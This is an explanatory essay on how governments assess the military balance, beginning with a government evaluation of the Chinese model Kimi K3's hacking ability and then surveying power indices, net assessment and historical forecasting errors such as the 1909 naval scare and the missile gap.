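# How governments read rapid AI capability gains as shifts in the military balance

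## What a military balance is and who judges it

The military balance is the relative ability of two or more states to get their way by force or the threat of it. Governments have long judged it by watching each other's armies, fleets and missiles. In the 2020s they began to watch artificial intelligence (AI) too, because a program that can find flaws in software or speed up weapons research might change what a state can do in a war. Their assessments of AI often start with test scores.

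Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent case. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a preliminary test of its hacking ability. One part of the test had 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed reported that the strongest comparison models achieved the result the testers were looking for on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

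Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, took the assessment as confirmation that America leads. Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited the same assessment in a letter to Lutnick's department, warning that Chinese models were advancing at a critical moment and that the risk to the United States was growing. An officer in Beijing could draw a third conclusion from the same table, which is also an official American measurement of how well American models break into software with their safeguards switched off.

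### The AI terms

In AI, a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American developer OpenAI, focuses on systems that plan, reason and coordinate, rather than programs that only recognise images or pick out targets.

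Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Pruet and colleagues say the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than ten-billion-fold since 2010, and roughly estimate that the United States has over five million specialised chips working on AI. For years, compute mattered most for training. Since late 2024, developers have also made large gains by letting a trained model reason for longer before it answers, which takes compute too. This makes rivals harder to assess, because a model that fails a task with little compute may succeed with more. A failed test therefore does not firmly establish the limit of what a well-supplied state could get out of the same model.

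A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI models are scored. CAISI combines the results of several benchmarks into one scale. On the chart it published with the Kimi K3 test, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points higher would solve about ten in eleven. The scale is useful for comparing models, but it measures only success on the chosen tasks. Kimi K3's place on it was also unusually uncertain, because the testers had only one benchmark, with 41 tasks, for estimating its hacking ability.

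An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters after the test. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers, where it can refuse requests and cut off users. Any military advantage from a closed model therefore goes to the country that can use it and deny it to others. An open-weight model is available to every country's armed forces, including rivals', from the day of release. It therefore makes little sense to count Kimi K3 entirely as a gain for China, even though a Chinese company built it.

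Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, left it out of his 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* because he expected narrow systems, built for one task, to matter most to armed forces over the following two decades. His example was AlphaGo, which could only play the board game Go. Frontier models are no longer narrow in this sense, whether or not they are close to AGI. His comparison of AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which are used in many weapons but are not weapons themselves, has held up better.

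### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

People who argue about military strength are often measuring different things. Some count inputs, which are the money, people and, for AI, chips that a state puts in. Others count outputs, the forces and systems that the state gets for them. A government facing a possible war most wants to know the outcome, meaning who would win a given contest, but nobody can count that in advance. Composite indices of national power, which add up measures such as population, steel production and military spending, rely heavily on inputs because figures for them are available.

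The aircraft carrier shows how poorly military outputs can predict outcomes. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. Because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it first thought of the carrier as a place to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as moving airfields and changed naval warfare. Counting ships would not have revealed this difference. Horowitz reserves the term "military innovation" for such changes in how a force organises itself and fights, and he said in 2018 that no use of AI had yet qualified.

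The effect of a military capability also depends on whether the other side has it, so an analyst cannot judge that effect by looking at one side alone. In Horowitz's example, the machine gun helped the attacker when only one army had it. Once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped to produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

A frontier model is hard to place in this scheme because it is an output for the company that spent several years' money on chips and staff to train it, but an input for an army. The army still has to build it into planning, logistics, a cyber unit or a drone before it affects a fight. Benchmark tables can mislead because they look like league tables, which record who won. In judging the military balance, benchmark results are an early indicator, more like steel production figures than a record of victories.

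Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment for the opposite case, in which the outputs stay the same but the outcome changes. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times faster. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on an enemy being unable to find them. Before the last of the twelve first went on patrol, detection science would have advanced fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The navy would have every submarine it had planned for, but they might no longer work as a deterrent. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast, though the logic also holds for smaller numbers. Pruet and colleagues work for a company with an interest in AI being seen as strategically important.

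Two countries therefore have several military balances, such as one for a blockade, one for a nuclear exchange and one for a campaign against power grids. An AI model may alter one of them without changing the others. Horowitz notes that technology also affects the balance through the economy, a slower route, because no country keeps its military superiority for long without the wealth to pay for it.

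### Who does the judging

Intelligence agencies collect information on what a rival has built, what it is buying, and what its leaders tell each other. They are also the main source of estimates about its intentions. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the agencies' work, and the office is shrinking. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that a senior official there was on leave and that staff on loan were believed to have returned to their home agencies.

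Net assessment staffs compare both sides' forces, organisation and plans in a specific contest, rather than counting one side's weapons. The best-known is the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which was founded in 1973 and led by Andrew Marshall for its first four decades. Its charter covered the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military power compared with that of other countries. In an account carried by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), Andrew Krepinevich credits the office with seeing early that China meant to overturn the American-led order, when conventional wisdom expected China to settle into it. Krepinevich once worked at the office, so his account may reflect some loyalty.

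The office's current status is unclear. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff to other posts and cancelled its contracts, in a memo reported in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The same evening the Pentagon's spokesman promised to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities, according to Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025). RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought the closure was at least partly political and cited an official post from the next day that linked the office to the "Russian collusion hoax". In October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office at a lower rank. Yet the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), current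 to August, still lists both the office and its director's post as disestablished and names no director after March 2025. Both accounts could be right if the restored office is now too junior for a list of senior posts, which does not claim to be complete. Either way, the staff whose whole purpose was two-sided comparison no longer reports directly to the Secretary.

Military academies and war colleges work more slowly. They run war games, write doctrine and teach officers what to expect of an opponent. In China, the Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' main research institute, does much of this work. Foreign analysts read its publications for clues to how Chinese commanders think about new technology, though such texts are better evidence of an army's goals than of its capabilities.

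The newest judges are the government bodies that test AI models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Britain's AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Neither is a military organisation. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, for example, covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. It compares the model with earlier American and Chinese frontier models, using CAISI's own tests and the developer's published results. Such comparisons lead to judgements like CAISI's statement in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

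Testers of this kind can slide from measuring a product to ranking a country. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, its summary placed them behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, then discussed possible risks to US national security. Those risks concerned security flaws and censorship in a product people were using, not Chinese forces, though a hurried reader could easily have thought otherwise. CAISI is also fragile. It had no leader in August 2026, which prompted Khanna's letter that month.

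The companies that build the models hold most of the information these bodies need about them. Pruet and colleagues compare this to the early Cold War, when thinking about deterrence depended on what nuclear scientists could explain. None of the senior American security figures they interviewed was confident of predicting where AI would lead. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, described decision-makers torn between "‘this will end the human race’ and ‘this can't add 4 digit numbers’".

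### From a test score to a policy

Between the appearance of a new model and a government's response there are five steps. Kimi K3 can stand as the example for each.

1. A government observes a gain. Testers find that the model can complete a simulated attack on a company network, one time in ten.
2. Analysts convert the gain into an estimate of military strength. They ask whether a Chinese cyber unit with this model could get into networks that people are actively defending, how many at once, and what it could do there that it could not do before.
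3. They compare the result with their own side's strength, which includes American models, American cyber units and the state of American defences.
4. They join the comparison to a guess about intentions: whether the rival would use the ability, against whom, and in what circumstances.
5. Leaders answer with policy. They may spend more, restrict exports, harden networks, open talks, or do nothing.

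The steps draw on three kinds of fact that are easily confused: what a system can do, what a state can do with it, and what another state believes about both. The July test is evidence of what the system can do and contains nothing about the People's Liberation Army. Lutnick's statement and Khanna's letter are evidence of what Americans believed.

Errors accumulate across the steps. If an analyst were right 80% of the time at each of the first four steps, and the errors were independent, the whole judgement would be right only about 41% of the time. Real errors are seldom independent. An agency that already fears a rival may overrate the rival's AI model, army and hostility together, making the overall estimate further off than the error at any one step would suggest.

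Public arguments tend to move straight from observation to policy. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, Hegseth justifies three technology memos, with new programmes for drone swarms, simulation and generative AI, by claiming that America's adversaries "are running a wartime arms race". That claim concerns how hard rivals are trying. It doesn't establish what forces their effort has produced or whether those forces would defeat American ones. Classified estimates may well fill that gap, but a speech is unlikely to include them. The Pentagon kept a net assessment office to do this work of conversion and comparison, whereas the testing bodies that supply most of the public numbers are set up for observation.

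The need to guess at intentions gives rise to the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Because the others cannot be sure what those measures are for, they respond in kind, and all of them may end up less secure than they began. Hegseth describes the drone swarms as a response to what rivals are doing, but analysts in Beijing observe them as a gain and start through the same five steps themselves.

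## How states measured relative power before AI

Scholars and governments spent decades trying to quantify national power before there were AI models to count. Some wanted to give every country a single score. Others doubted that such a score could mean much and instead studied possible wars one at a time.

### Adding up resources

The best-known single number is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It comes from the Correlates of War project, which the American political scientist J. David Singer began in 1963 to study war statistically. The index uses six quantities for each state, each expressed as a share of the world total, and takes their mean:

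CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

A state with a tenth of the world's total in every component would score 0.1, and the scores of all states add up to 1. For 2007, China scored about 0.199 and the United States about 0.142. India came third with 0.073, and Russia fifth with 0.039.

On this measure China was the strongest country in the world when it had no aircraft carrier in service and the United States had eleven. Steel accounts for most of China's lead. China made over a third of the world's steel that year and the United States about 7%. Steel counts for one-sixth of the index, so this difference contributes nearly 0.05 to a total gap of less than 0.06. Steel output was a reasonable guide to war potential in 1940, but it is a poor guide to which countries can build stealth aircraft.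 The index also counts all soldiers equally, regardless of training and equipment, which helps to put North Korea above Canada and Bangladesh above Australia.

Singer had plenty of competition. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a study for the US Army by the research institute RAND, surveyed the field. Clifford German's index of 1960 added up land, population, industry and military size, then multiplied the sum by a factor for nuclear capability. In 1975 Ray Cline proposed the formula

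perceived power = (critical mass + economic capacity + military capacity) × (strategy + will)

where critical mass means population and territory. Because Cline multiplied, a country with no strategy and no will would score zero however large its arsenal. This captures something that CINC misses. It also means that an analyst who doubles his guess about strategy and will doubles the country's power. The US Army nevertheless used variants of Cline's formula in its estimates of long-range trends.

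Making the indices more complex seems to have added very little. The political scientists Richard Merritt and Dina Zinnes, whose comparison Tellis and colleagues report, found that the indices put the same countries at the top regardless of which variables they used. Measures with a single variable, such as national income or energy consumption, did about as well as the elaborate ones. This agreement doesn't confirm that the rankings were right, because the formulas drew on much the same gross quantities and probably shared the same errors. Some of these indicators had classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers before 1991, when the Soviet Union fell apart and Iraq lost the Gulf War in about six weeks.

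### Subtracting the costs

Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross indicators such as population and gross domestic product (GDP) are misleading because they leave out what a country owes and must spend. China, for example, has to feed, house and police more than a billion people before it can pay for a navy. He would instead measure power by subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets.

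A full ledger is hard to compile, so Beckley also uses a short cut, multiplying GDP by GDP per head. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion among scholars of his book on the subject, describes GDP per head as his proxy for military efficiency. With rounded GDP figures at market exchange rates, the calculation for 2007 looks like this:

| 2007 | China | United States | US figure ÷ Chinese figure |
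|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.199 | 0.142 | 0.7 |
| GDP | $3.6 trillion | $14.5 trillion | 4 |
| GDP per head | $2,700 | $48,000 | 18 |
| GDP × GDP per head (thousand trillions) | 10 | 700 | about 70 |

For the same year, CINC thus puts China ahead of the United States by two-fifths, while Beckley's short cut puts the United States ahead seventyfold. The results differ mainly because the two measures treat population in opposite ways. Beckley's short cut multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which equals GDP squared divided by population, so for a given output each additional person lowers the score. In CINC each additional person raises the score, and raises it further by living in a city or joining the army.

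Neither treatment is right for every war. A large population strains a treasury, but it also supplies soldiers in a long war of attrition. On the figures above, Italy would have been about eight times as powerful as China in 2007, which few military planners would accept. Part of that gap comes from the exchange rate used to compare GDP. If a dollar bought two and a half times as much in China as in America, Chinese GDP and GDP per head would both rise by that factor, so their product would rise by its square, a little over six. China would then be roughly level with Italy. The United States would still come first, but its lead over China would shrink from about seventy to one to about eleven to one.

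Disagreement over how to measure power leads scholars to disagree about how many great powers there are, even when they study the same countries within a few years of each other. Beckley claims in his book's subtitle that America will remain the world's sole superpower. Lind (2024) argues in *Back to Bipolarity* that China's rise has created a balance of power between two great powers. She cites an essay by the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong that dates the bipolar world to 2019, and a 2023 article by Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper that calls the world multipolar.

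### Chinese and Soviet measures

Chinese scholars took up the subject in the 1980s as "comprehensive national power" (*zonghe guoli*), and the term entered official documents in 1992. They built on the formulas of German, Singer and Cline. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Academy of Military Science and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations have each devised their own index. One scheme sorts 23 indicators into eight kinds of resource: economic, natural, capital, knowledge and technology, government, military, international and cultural.

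CINC and Beckley's shortcut leave out government, culture and international standing. Chinese writers also count discourse power, meaning the ability to set the terms in which other countries discuss an issue. Including such factors makes sense because a state that can persuade its neighbours to close their ports to an enemy may need fewer ships, but the resulting ranking can depend on how each factor is weighted. Suppose country A scores 80 for military resources and 40 for culture, while country B scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, B leads by 65 to 60. With 70% of the weight on military resources, A leads by 68 to 59. Battles and crises don't show which weights are correct, so an institute's ranking partly reflects the institute's own view of what power is.

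Soviet analysts used a looser idea, the correlation of forces. Deane (1976) traced the idea through Soviet speeches and journals in *The Soviet Concept of the "Correlation of Forces"*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency. Soviet writers regarded the Western "balance of power" as essentially a military estimate, while their own concept started from the worldwide class struggle, in which armies were only one factor.

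*Kommunist*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a detailed list of the factors in 1974. The economic ones included output per head, labour productivity and the state of applied science. The military ones covered weapons, but also soldiers' morale, commanders' training and how a force thinks about operations. The political ones included how broad a government's support was and how fast it could take decisions. Analysts were also to judge international movements by their size, influence and cohesion, which CINC has no measure of. A Soviet analyst of the 1970s would have counted an anti-colonial movement in Africa, or a large communist party in Western Europe, as part of the balance.

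The *Kommunist* article did not pretend that anyone could add all this up. Its author thought that the list served for one region or one moment, and for short-term forecasts. For the world as a whole there were too many factors, some of them unpredictable. Soviet writers also allowed for "wandering" values, actors with no fixed side in the struggle; Deane suggests Egypt in the Middle East as an example. He concludes that the worldwide assessment was essentially intuitive, a feel for events. (The KGB, the Soviet security service, later tried to compute the balance by machine.)

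The concept could produce good judgement about a specific decision. In January 1918 the Bolsheviks had to choose whether to accept Germany's harsh peace terms. Lenin argued that they must, because the peasants whose support the revolution needed would not fight a revolutionary war then. His colleagues preferred Trotsky's plan to stop fighting without signing anything. The Germans attacked within days of Trotsky announcing this, and imposed harsher terms in March.

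The Soviet measure did much worse when applied to the whole world over decades. The major shifts that Soviet writers identified, after the 1917 revolution, after the Second World War and around 1969–70, all favoured socialism, which is a reason to distrust the measure. The 1961 Party Programme predicted that by 1970 the Soviet Union would overtake the richest capitalist countries in production per head, but it never did.

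Outsiders who borrowed the idea could also misjudge the balance. In 1987 a Los Angeles Times commentary, *Correlation of Forces Turning Toward Soviets*, recommended the concept to Americans because it included national will, political consensus and the cohesion of alliances, and gave trends as much weight as present capabilities. Its headline suggested that the trend then favoured Moscow, but the Soviet Union dissolved four years later.

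### Marshall and the particular war

In 1966, seven years before he took charge of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, Andrew Marshall argued against measuring military power by counting troops and weapons. *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall 1966), written at RAND, called the usual tables of such counts an evasion of the problem. People often said that American forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960, but Marshall thought it unclear what this meant, since other countries' forces had grown as well. He saw power as the ability of one country's forces to deal with another's in a given contingency, meaning a specific war in a specific place.

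Marshall used the German attack of 1940 to show how counts of forces mislead. The French and British had forces similar to Germany's in size and equipment, which would usually suggest a stalemate, but they lost the campaign in six weeks. The calculations available in 1966 mostly assumed that both sides would handle their forces equally well. Marshall considered that one of the less likely situations in a real war, where human error, misguided doctrine and stodgy planning are normal.

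The scenario matters because forces have to reach the fight and be supplied there. Marshall described an attempt to map this in Asia, in which analysts drew lines showing where the United States and China could each support a given number of units with the existing transport. The two could support equal forces at points rather far inside the continent. Even on India's northern border, next to China, the comparison was better for the United States than people commonly supposed.

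Marshall also doubted that power is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. A naval power may be able to defeat an island state, and the island may be able to hold off a neighbour that has a huge army but no landing ships. Yet that neighbour may beat the naval power in a war on the neighbour's border. No ranking of these three countries is correct, but any index that gives each country a single number will rank them. For the same reason, adding up the strength of an alliance's members is risky. Their forces differ in training and support, and their interests may differ in a crisis.

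Much of the paper concerns asymmetry, meaning differences in kind between the two sides' forces. Military planners tended to respond to an opponent's bombers by buying more bombers, though bombers seldom fight each other and better air defences might have been more useful. Marshall thought this habit let planners avoid hard calculations about what would happen in a war. It also suited services that spent peacetime worrying about budgets and careers. Balance sheets that compare tanks with tanks and missiles with missiles have the same fault. It is often more informative to compare one side's weapon with whatever the other side has to stop it.

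Arms control planners had also come to equate a fair arrangement with a symmetrical one. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates wanted to monitor ground troops in Central Europe. Each side tried to persuade the other. Marshall pointed out that the West could have offered to let the Soviets monitor Western armies in exchange for monitoring Soviet missiles. No one proposed this trade because it was not symmetrical.

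Totals are also a poor guide to where a competition is heading. Most of a large country's military budget in any year goes to programmes it has already chosen, so its forces change slowly. Marshall estimated that an analyst who knows the current programmes can forecast roughly four or five years ahead. Forecasts beyond that depend on how the rival's military bureaucracy behaves, which Marshall thought nobody understood well enough. He and his colleague Joseph Loftus had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed after 1945, and he concluded that the standard explanation, that Soviet leaders chose a doctrine and then bought the weapons for it, was substantially wrong. The atomic bomb, the missile programmes and the new emphasis on air defence all began under Stalin, when the military journals were stagnant, and the lively debates of the mid-1950s changed the forces very little.

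Analysts also misjudged whose interests Soviet officers represented. When a Soviet tank marshal argued in the 1960s against spending on rockets at the expense of conventional forces, Western readers took him for a conservative thinker, but Marshall thought he was speaking for the tank forces and defending their budget. RAND's own war games showed how much real opponents differ from rational ones. Players who designed forces for imaginary red and blue sides scrapped old systems faster and wasted less than real militaries do.

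Net assessment grew out of these objections. Analysts describe their own side's forces, now and in future, describe the opponent's, and estimate how the two would fare against each other in a set of contingencies. They look for asymmetries that one side could exploit and for trends that would change the estimate. The Lexington Institute's *Time For A New Military Net Assessment* says the process looked ahead to changes in technology, defence budgets and even alliances.

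The weak point is the estimate of how the forces would fare. Marshall had no reliable method for this in 1966, and a generation later he still had none for new technology. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile assessment of his career, quotes him conceding in 1999 that analysts "do not have an analytic framework" for the effects of information warfare. By then he had studied the military uses of information technology for almost twenty years. The article treats the remark as a hedge, but it was also an honest description of the field at the time. Net assessment relies heavily on the judgement of its practitioners, which outsiders can seldom check because most of the work is secret.

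### RAND's attempt to include conversion

In 2000, Tellis and colleagues tried to keep a systematic checklist while including more of what Marshall found missing. They divided national power into three parts. National resources are the familiar inputs of people, money and materials, plus technology and enterprise. National performance is the ability of a state and its society to recognise outside pressures and mobilise resources in response. Military capability is the result, and they treated it as the form of power that ultimately matters between states.

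They gave innovation a larger role than the older indices had. In their account a country becomes powerful by dominating a cycle of economic innovation and then using the proceeds to build effective forces. Leading in a new industry is therefore only half of the process. The other half depends on what they call conversion capability, for which they list five influences:

- the threats a country faces and its strategy for meeting them
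- relations between its soldiers and its political leaders
- contacts with foreign armed forces, from which it can learn
- doctrine, training and organisation
- the capacity of the armed forces to innovate

The size of a country's military was an incomplete measure of its power. Israel's small forces defeated larger opponents in the 1960s and 1970s, while China, which had the world's largest military in 2000, was judged unable to project significant power beyond its borders. Threat seems to partly explain Israel's effectiveness. New Zealand also had a modern economy and an educated population, but with no enemy nearby it had built very different forces.

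The framework is meant for close study of a few major powers, one at a time, and it produces a profile of each instead of a score. Much of the information is hard to collect, and some of it may be unobtainable. Tellis and colleagues also say that their measures describe what goes into an effective force and do not predict how a particular battle would end. Analysts still have to compare two countries' profiles and judge how a war between them would go.

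### Predicting who prevails

The obvious test of a measure of power is whether the side with more of it wins. Beckley argues that net resources are a better guide than gross resources to how great powers' wars and disputes have ended. This gives net resources an advantage over indexes that nobody has checked against outcomes, but the claim is only about averages. Every resource index in this section would have put the United States far above North Vietnam, which won its war in 1975, two years after American troops had left. North Vietnam cared more about the outcome and could bear higher losses for longer, and measures such as GDP and steel production don't capture either factor.

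Wars are also a skewed sample for testing measures of power. If both governments expect the same side to win, the weaker one will often give way before any fighting starts. The wars that do happen therefore include an unusual number in which the balance was close or somebody had misjudged it. A measure could be good at predicting who backs down in a crisis and still look poor when tested against wars alone. Wars between great powers are also rare. Since 1945 the clearest example is the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea, which ended with the front line close to where the war had begun.

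Analysts can check the forecasts that feed into a judgement of the military balance more easily than the judgement itself. If they forecast how many missiles or battleships a rival will have in five years, they can compare that number with the actual count when the time comes.

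## Forecasts and facts in the naval and nuclear competitions

Before 1914 the Royal Navy forecast how many modern battleships Germany would have in three years. American intelligence agencies later did the same for Soviet bombers and missiles. Historians can now compare many of these forecasts with the true numbers. The best-known ones were far too high, but some lesser-known ones were far too low.

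### HMS Dreadnought and the two-power standard

Britain judged its safety at sea by a rule called the two-power standard. As Seligmann explains in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the public took it to mean that the Royal Navy should have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two navies combined. (A battle cruiser had a battleship's guns, but was faster and had thinner armour.)

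The word "modern" mattered because of HMS Dreadnought, which Britain laid down in October 1905 and completed in December 1906. She carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and her steam turbines made her about three knots faster. Admirals soon concluded that older battleships could not match her. Britain had more of those older ships than anyone else, so it lost the most from the change. Germany had little hope of catching up in old battleships, but now it only had to match Britain's output of new ones. *The Naval Scare of 1909*, a study of the crisis that followed, dates the sharpening of the Anglo-German race to the British ships of 1906 and 1907.

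Critics accused Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, of throwing away Britain's naval lead. He could reply that it would not have lasted. Japan had laid down a ship designed to carry only heavy guns five months before Dreadnought, and the US Congress had authorised two such ships. Dreadnoughts also created a problem for Germany, which had to widen the Kiel Canal before they could use it and finished the work only in 1914.

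The dreadnought also made British intelligence on German shipbuilding out of date. In September 1905 Captain Reginald Allenby, the naval attaché in Berlin, had reported that German yards could deliver ten battleships within five years. Many of the slips used for older battleships were too small for a dreadnought, so his successor had to redo the assessment.

British planners expected Germany to have no more than 13 dreadnoughts (a term that came to include battle cruisers) by the spring of 1912, based on its published building programme. They expected Britain to have 18. On those figures, Britain would meet the two-power standard only if the third-largest navy had four or fewer.

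### The naval scare of 1909

In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships whose contracts were not due until the following April. Captain Herbert Heath, the new attaché, confirmed the story and added that shipbuilders were collecting materials. The Admiralty then turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran the artillery and shipbuilding side of the arms company Vickers. When a yard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw work under way on the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, which made guns and armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year's work, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

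Most of this was accurate. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two ships early, saying he did it to get a better price. British officers then wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be finished early, and combined this with what they already believed about German shipyards. In 1906 the attaché Philip Dumas had estimated that the yards, at full capacity, could build nine of the largest battleships, three battle cruisers, 34 small cruisers and 99 destroyers in two years and nine months. Gun mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty also watched Krupp's works at Essen, which were growing by about five acres a year. By July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought Germany would be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year. An Admiralty assessment two months earlier had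 put Britain's own maximum at six.

The officers had studied hulls and guns carefully, but Seligmann finds little sign that they had considered armour plate. One combine made almost all of it for the German navy and regularly delivered late. The navy office caused further delays with hasty design changes and late inspections. German yards therefore needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, while Slade expected them to need little more than two years. The count of ships ready in April 1912 includes every ship begun by February 1910 if building takes 26 months, but only those begun by February 1909 if it takes 38, which removes a whole year's programme.

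The Admiralty calculated that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 and might have 21, but Germany had only ten. Three of the seven excess ships in the main forecast were unrelated to secret orders, because the earlier figure of 13 already included them.

The policy had been settled long before 1912. The government ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. For 1909 the Admiralty wanted six and ministers who wanted to limit spending pushed for fewer, but crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain built eight. The expense led directly to David Lloyd George's "people's budget" of 1909, which set off one of the largest constitutional fights in modern British history.

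Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and some of it did come from contractors. H. H. Mulliner, who had been warning the government about Krupp since 1906, managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which stood to gain from any increase in naval spending. The Admiralty saw the problem, and one senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", which the attachés' reports supplied. The Admiralty seems to have been less wary of Dawson, whom it trusted as a former officer, although his employer, Vickers, also sold guns and warships to the navy. Governments that rely on AI companies for information about AI have a similar difficulty.

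The historian Nicholas Lambert has suggested that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany to win funding. Seligmann makes a good case that the Admiralty's own fear was sincere in 1909. Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, had firmly opposed naval spending and put his career at risk by changing sides. One of the admirals gave the same figures, 17 and 21, in a private letter to a colleague whom he had no reason to mislead. The navy's internal handbooks still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913. But the admirals, though sincere, were not even-handed. Dumas later claimed to have told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. A letter of Fisher's from that month gives nearly the same explanation. The Admiralty therefore had an innocent and largely correct explanation for the early orders before the scare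 began, but it acted on a more frightening one.

### The Soviet bomb and the bomber gap

The first big American misjudgement of Soviet weapons was an underestimate. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union could not test an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and that mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris a few days later, but the agency's analysts repeated the same dates in a memorandum of 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

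American forecasters had overestimated how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to find uranium, and they knew too little about how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project. If their central forecast had been right, Truman would have had nearly four more years before facing a nuclear rival. In January 1950 he ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

A few years later the agencies erred in the opposite direction. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western attachés counted 28 new long-range jet bombers. The Soviet air force had reportedly flown the same ten aircraft past twice, adding eight others the second time. American analysts inferred that the bomber was in mass production and calculated how many Soviet factories could build. By 1956 their estimates for 1960 had reached about 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 in 1960, and American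 analysts still estimated only 195 heavy bombers and tankers in 1972.

The US Air Force, which wanted more B-52 bombers, argued for the higher estimates, and in 1956 Congress added about $900 million to its budget. That July the U-2 spy plane began to photograph Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. The surprise of 1949 may have made analysts readier to believe in a fast Soviet build-up, and it had certainly made it damaging to be caught out again.

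### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. The rocket was a version of the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before the United States had a working one, and American analysts then had to judge how many the Soviets would build.

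American intelligence agencies forecast Soviet missile numbers in National Intelligence Estimates, which set out their agreed judgements. In December 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype missiles by mid-1959. In August 1958 they wrote that it had the "technical and industrial capability" to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In early 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such forecasts by claiming that rockets were coming off the assembly line like sausages.

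Some estimates described several possible Soviet ICBM programmes instead of one expected programme. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, set out three, A, B and C, all of which assumed that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs in quantity. Under B, the most threatening, the Soviet Union would be able to severely damage most American bomber bases in a single salvo by mid-1961. Under A, it would have that capability late in 1961. C, a smaller programme, would threaten cities sometime that year.

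The agencies disagreed, roughly in line with their budgets. According to CIA analysts' *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the previous year's forecasts were these:

- **Air Force:** 200 missiles in mid-1961 and 700 in mid-1963
- **CIA:** 150 and 400
- **Army and Navy:** 50 and 200

The Air Force would operate the American ICBMs built in response to Soviet ones, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Even the lowest forecast of Soviet ICBMs for 1961 was more than ten times the real number.

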